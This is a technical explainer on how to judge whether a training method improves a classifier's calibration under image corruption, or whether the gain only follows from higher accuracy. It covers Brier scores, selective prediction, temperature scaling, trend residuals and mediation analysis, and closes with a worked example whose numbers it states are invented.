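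Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, applied the same method to a Vision Transformer, setting every confidence to the accuracy measured on separate images. On clean ImageNet, ECE fell from 9.42 to 0.18 points, compared with 2.59 after temperature scaling, while accuracy stayed at 85.14%. But the Brier score over all 1,000 classes rose from 0.227 to 0.275, partly because the method spread the leftover probability evenly over the other 999 classes, leaving almost none for the true class when the prediction was wrong. Chidambaram and Ge recommend always reporting a score like the Brier score alongside ECE and accuracy.

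The Brier score also allows an exact version of the accounting test, without bins. If an answer changes from wrong to right while its confidence stays at $c$, its contribution to the score falls by $2c-1$, from $c^2$ to $(1-c)^2$. If a tenth of all answers change from wrong to right at 80% confidence and nothing else changes, the score falls by 0.06. A larger fall must involve changes in confidence.

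Refinement also depends on accuracy, however. If a network gives every answer the same confidence, its refinement is $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is its accuracy. This falls from 0.2275 at 65% accuracy to 0.1275 at 85%, although the network's confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Refinement is therefore most informative when comparing networks of equal accuracy.

When confidence varies within bins, the two terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes replacing fixed bins with isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing curve of accuracy against confidence. Miscalibration is then how much the score improves when the curve's values replace the original confidences.

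### Selective prediction as a separate test

A more practical test is to let the network decline its least confident answers and measure its accuracy on the rest. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares this accuracy with that of an ideal ranking, which accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If a network has accuracy $a$ and accepts a share $s$ of the images, the ideal accuracy is 100% when $s$ is at most $a$, and $a/s$ when $s$ is larger. For example, a network that is right 70% of the time and accepts 80% of the images can be at most 87.5% accurate on those it accepts.

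On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling greatly improved the ECE of three networks but left them about as far from the ideal ranking as before. Ensembles of five networks came closest to the ideal, because averaging changes the order of the answers. On CIFAR-10-C, the gap from the ideal ranking grew with the severity of the corruption. In an extreme case from Lehmann and colleagues, encoders accepted nearly all images under the heaviest clouds, although mean accuracy had fallen to 15%.

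Measuring each network's shortfall from the ideal ranking at its own accuracy doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. Averaged over all shares of images declined, a network with accuracy $a$ that ranks its answers at random falls short of the ideal by $-a \ln a$, which is 25 points at 70% accuracy but only 9.5 at 90%. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) point out that AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one, describes a different task for each network because each makes its own mistakes. They prefer plots of accuracy against the share of images declined.

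Neither selective prediction nor refinement tells us why calibration improved, only whether the network also became better at recognising its mistakes.

### Recalibrating every network in the same way

Two networks may differ in ECE just because one training method makes confidence generally higher. Ashukha and colleagues argue that researchers should compare methods only after giving each one its best temperature. They found, for example, that averaging an ensemble's predictions over randomly cropped copies of ImageNet images raised accuracy but worsened the log-likelihood, a score based on the probability given to the true class. After temperature scaling, the log-likelihood was better with cropping than without it, because the scaling corrected the shift in confidence that cropping had caused.

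Their experiments used clean images. For corrupted ones, it is useful to repeat the comparison with two temperatures, because they remove different things.

Fitting a temperature on clean images removes differences in confidence that are already present on those images, such as those from label smoothing. Any remaining difference in ECE on corrupted images comes mostly from how accuracy and confidence respond to the corruption. If a recalibrated standard network is as well calibrated on corrupted images as the augmented network, that level of calibration didn't require higher accuracy, but the comparison can't show how the augmented network achieved its calibration.

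An oracle temperature also removes average overconfidence on the corrupted images themselves. It leaves miscalibration that no single temperature can fix, such as overconfidence in some bins and underconfidence in others. Researchers can avoid fitting and testing on the same images by using what Ashukha and colleagues call test-time cross-validation. They randomly split the test set in half, fit a temperature on each half, measure the result on the other half, and average over five such splits.

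Fitting a separate oracle temperature for each severity removes the average overconfidence at that severity, while a single temperature for all five can leave a network underconfident on mild corruption and overconfident on severe corruption. Minderer and colleagues used the fitted temperatures to measure confidence. For most of their models, the temperature was slightly above 1 on clean images and rose as corruption increased. If a network's confidence fell as much as its accuracy, its temperature would stay about the same at every severity.

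Two methods can have equal ECEs at oracle temperatures but differ in usefulness. If an augmentation makes confidence fall appropriately on foggy images, oracle temperature scaling gives the standard network the same benefit, but only by using labels that a deployed system wouldn't have. The comparison therefore misses an advantage that the augmentation would have in use.

### Fitting a trend over many models

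The predictive reading requires a trend across many networks tested on the same images. Minderer and colleagues used the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood, both of which were highly correlated with classification error. For each dataset they fitted

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i$$

where $x_i$ is model $i$'s error rate and $y_i$ its score. The residual, $y_i - (\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i)$, is negative for a model that scores better than its accuracy predicts. They applied this to clean ImageNet and to natural shifts such as ImageNet-R. The differences between model families were largely the same as with ECE, and they were easier to see than in the raw scores.

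A straight line is a reasonable choice for relating the Brier score to accuracy. Yang and colleagues proved that the top-label version changes linearly with accuracy if the distributions of confidence among right answers and among wrong answers both stay fixed. But a residual in the Brier score or log-likelihood doesn't measure calibration alone, because both scores also improve when confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. The residual may also be small compared with the noise. Among the ensembles that Ashukha and colleagues studied, the log-likelihood at the best temperature had a correlation above 0.95 with accuracy, which leaves little variation for anything else to explain.

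A calibration residual comes from the same calculation with ECE as the score. Suppose that, for standard networks with error rates between 25% and 50%, the trend is

$$\mathrm{ECE} = 4 + 0.45 \times \text{error rate}$$

with both in percentage points. For a new method with a 5% error rate, this predicts an ECE of 6.25 points. But an overconfident network with that error rate can't have an ECE above 5, so it would get a favourable residual of at least 1.25 points however poor its confidence was. A method far more accurate than the rest therefore needs comparison networks near its own accuracy, not a longer line.

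The trend line should also be fitted without the new method, since an extreme point pulls the line towards itself and shrinks its own residual. Each severity should have a separate trend line, because pooling severities can create a false correlation. Even then, the residual depends on which networks are included in the fit.

### Training networks of equal accuracy

The approach that takes the most compute is to train new networks until a standard one and an augmented one are equally accurate on the same corrupted images. Researchers can enlarge the standard network or train it longer, or they can shrink the augmented one or stop its training early. If no network matches exactly, they can interpolate between two sizes.

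Matching accuracy rules out overall accuracy as the source of any remaining difference in calibration, but the adjustment used to match it may be a source, because size and training time have their own effects on confidence. In one pair of Vision Transformers that Minderer and colleagues compared on clean ImageNet, the larger model had a lower error rate (11.8% against 19.4%) but a higher ECE (1.7 points against 1.0). If an enlarged standard network is worse calibrated than an augmented one of the same accuracy, its size may be part of the reason. Shrinking the augmented network instead has the same problem. If size raises overconfidence in both networks, either adjustment favours the augmentation, because it makes the standard network larger relative to the augmented one.

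Other differences between encoders need checking too. Lehmann and colleagues put the same kind of classifier on every encoder and tuned it for accuracy, not calibration. They had let each encoder use whichever colour and infrared bands gave it the best accuracy, so they also checked two datasets on which every encoder received ordinary colour images. On clean images, ECE was almost identical, at 2.3 points for encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images and 2.4 for the others. Under clouds at severity 3, it was 44 points for the satellite and aerial encoders and 25 for the others, so the choice of bands didn't explain the difference.

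Tuning on the test corruptions would also spoil the comparison. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz and colleagues fixed the strength of label smoothing and entropy regularization for all eight tasks based on calibration on ordinary images, because a practitioner wouldn't have the shifted images in advance.

Matched models can also be compared image by image. Abe and colleagues did this for a ResNet-18 ensemble and a single wider network, measuring how much each improved on one ResNet-18. The correlation between the two improvements was 0.81 on clean CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on a newly collected test set, about what they would expect from two matched ensembles. The ensemble and the wider network helped on largely the same images, which matching their averages alone wouldn't have established.

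Matching networks across severities instead takes less training, but it is a weaker test because the images differ as well as the networks. For example, an evaluation might compare a standard network at severity 2 with an augmented one at severity 4 if both are 70% accurate. Su and colleagues found that a network's confidence depends on how damaged an image looks, even when the loss of accuracy is the same. A difference between the standard and augmented networks could therefore come from the training or from the extra damage at severity 4.

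### Why accuracy is not an ordinary control variable

In an ordinary controlled comparison, researchers hold fixed a variable that could influence both the choice of method and the result. If one group tests a new augmentation only on large networks, network size is a confounder, and comparing networks of equal size removes its effect. But the augmentation itself changes accuracy, so holding accuracy fixed removes part of the effect under study.

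Yang and colleagues justify their reweighting by comparing the choice of model to a medical treatment and treating accuracy as a confounder. But whether an answer is right depends on which model gave it, so accuracy is a mediator, a step through which the choice of model may affect the outcome. Their calculation still answers the accounting question, but the analogy doesn't justify reading the result as a causal estimate.

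Mediation analysis splits the total effect in two. Let $E(m, a)$ be the ECE of a network trained with method $m$ and held at accuracy $a$. Let method 0 be standard training, which reaches accuracy $a_0$, and method 1 the augmentation, which reaches $a_1$. Then

$$E(1,a_1)-E(0,a_0) = \bigl[E(1,a_0)-E(0,a_0)\bigr] + \bigl[E(1,a_1)-E(1,a_0)\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the direct effect, the change in calibration without any change in accuracy. The second is the change in calibration that comes through accuracy. On the causal reading, calibration merely follows accuracy if the direct effect is zero.

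$E(1,a_0)$, the ECE of an augmented network that is only as accurate as the standard one, is difficult to measure because nobody can set a network's accuracy directly. Researchers have to change something else, such as the network's size, and assume that this affects calibration only through accuracy. If halving a network's size also makes it less confident at a given accuracy, the direct effect will look larger than it is.

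Comparing networks that happen to be equally accurate still relies on the assumption, because something else must have made up for the missing augmentation. That could be more data or a better architecture, and either might affect calibration too. Rabanser and Papernot mention a related problem with mixup and similar methods, which change accuracy and the ranking of answers at the same time, making it hard to attribute an improvement to either. The best available check is to match accuracy in several ways. If the estimates agree, they are less likely to be artifacts of the matching.

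### A worked evaluation

All the numbers in this example are invented. Two networks have the same design, but one uses standard training and the other is trained with a new augmentation. Both are overconfident in every bin, so the ECE equals the signed gap.

| Images | Standard: accuracy | Standard: confidence | Standard: ECE | Augmented: accuracy | Augmented: confidence | Augmented: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
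| Clean | 95% | 97% | 2 points | 95% | 96% | 1 point |
| Moderate corruption | 75% | 89% | 14 points | 85% | 92% | 7 points |
| Severe corruption | 55% | 80% | 25 points | 70% | 82% | 12 points |

Under severe corruption, accuracy rises by 15 points and ECE falls by 13. Mean confidence rises slightly, so the accuracy gain can account for the whole improvement. The standard network's mean confidence is 86.8% on right answers and 71.7% on wrong ones. If those averages had stayed the same, the formula from Yang and colleagues would give a fall of 15 × (1 − 0.868 + 0.717), or 12.7 points, which is almost exactly the actual fall, so the accounting reading holds.

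The trend for standard networks, 4 + 0.45 times the error rate, also describes this test set. At the augmented network's 30% error rate, it predicts an ECE of 17.5 points, so the calibration residual is −5.5 points. If standard networks typically fall within 2 points of the line, this is a large departure, and the comparison needs no extrapolation, so the predictive reading fails.

To test the causal reading, the researchers train three more networks and recalibrate all five. The table shows the results under severe corruption, with ECE in points.

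| Network | Accuracy | ECE as trained | ECE, clean-fitted temperature | ECE, oracle temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55% | 25 | 21 | 3 |
| Smaller, augmented | 55% | 19 | 16 | 3 |
| Augmented | 70% | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| Larger, standard | 70% | 17 | 13 | 2 |
| Standard, more training images | 70% | 14 | 10 | 2 |

At 55% accuracy, the augmentation lowers ECE by 6 points, from 25 to 19. At 70%, it lowers ECE by 5 points compared with the larger network, but by only 2 compared with the one trained on more images. So between 2 and 6 of the original 13 points remain when accuracy is equal. The clean-fitted temperature reduces these differences by only a point each, which means they don't come mainly from lower confidence on clean images. The oracle temperature removes them, so a suitable change in confidence would have given the standard networks the same calibration.

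To test whether the augmented network's confidence better indicates which of its answers are wrong, the researchers split the severely corrupted images into a higher-confidence half and a lower-confidence half. For simplicity, every answer within a half has the same confidence.

| Network | Confidence in the two halves | Accuracy in the two halves | Squared calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
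|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95%, 65% | 80%, 30% | 0.0725 | 0.1850 | 0.2575 |
| Larger, standard | 99%, 75% | 92%, 48% | 0.0389 | 0.1616 | 0.2005 |
| Augmented | 97%, 67% | 92%, 48% | 0.0193 | 0.1616 | 0.1809 |

The augmented network has better refinement than the original standard network, but exactly the same refinement as the larger standard network. If a user accepted only the more confident half of the predictions from the augmented network or the larger one, 92% of them would be right. At equal accuracy, the augmented network's advantage is therefore that its overall level of confidence matches its accuracy better, which doesn't help a user find mistakes.

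Most of the calibration gain probably follows from the accuracy gain, but perhaps not all of it. The 2-point difference from the network with more training images may be a separate effect, but it could also be chance if retraining the same network from a different random start typically moves its ECE by a point or two. The researchers would need several runs of both networks before claiming that the augmentation improves calibration independently of accuracy.
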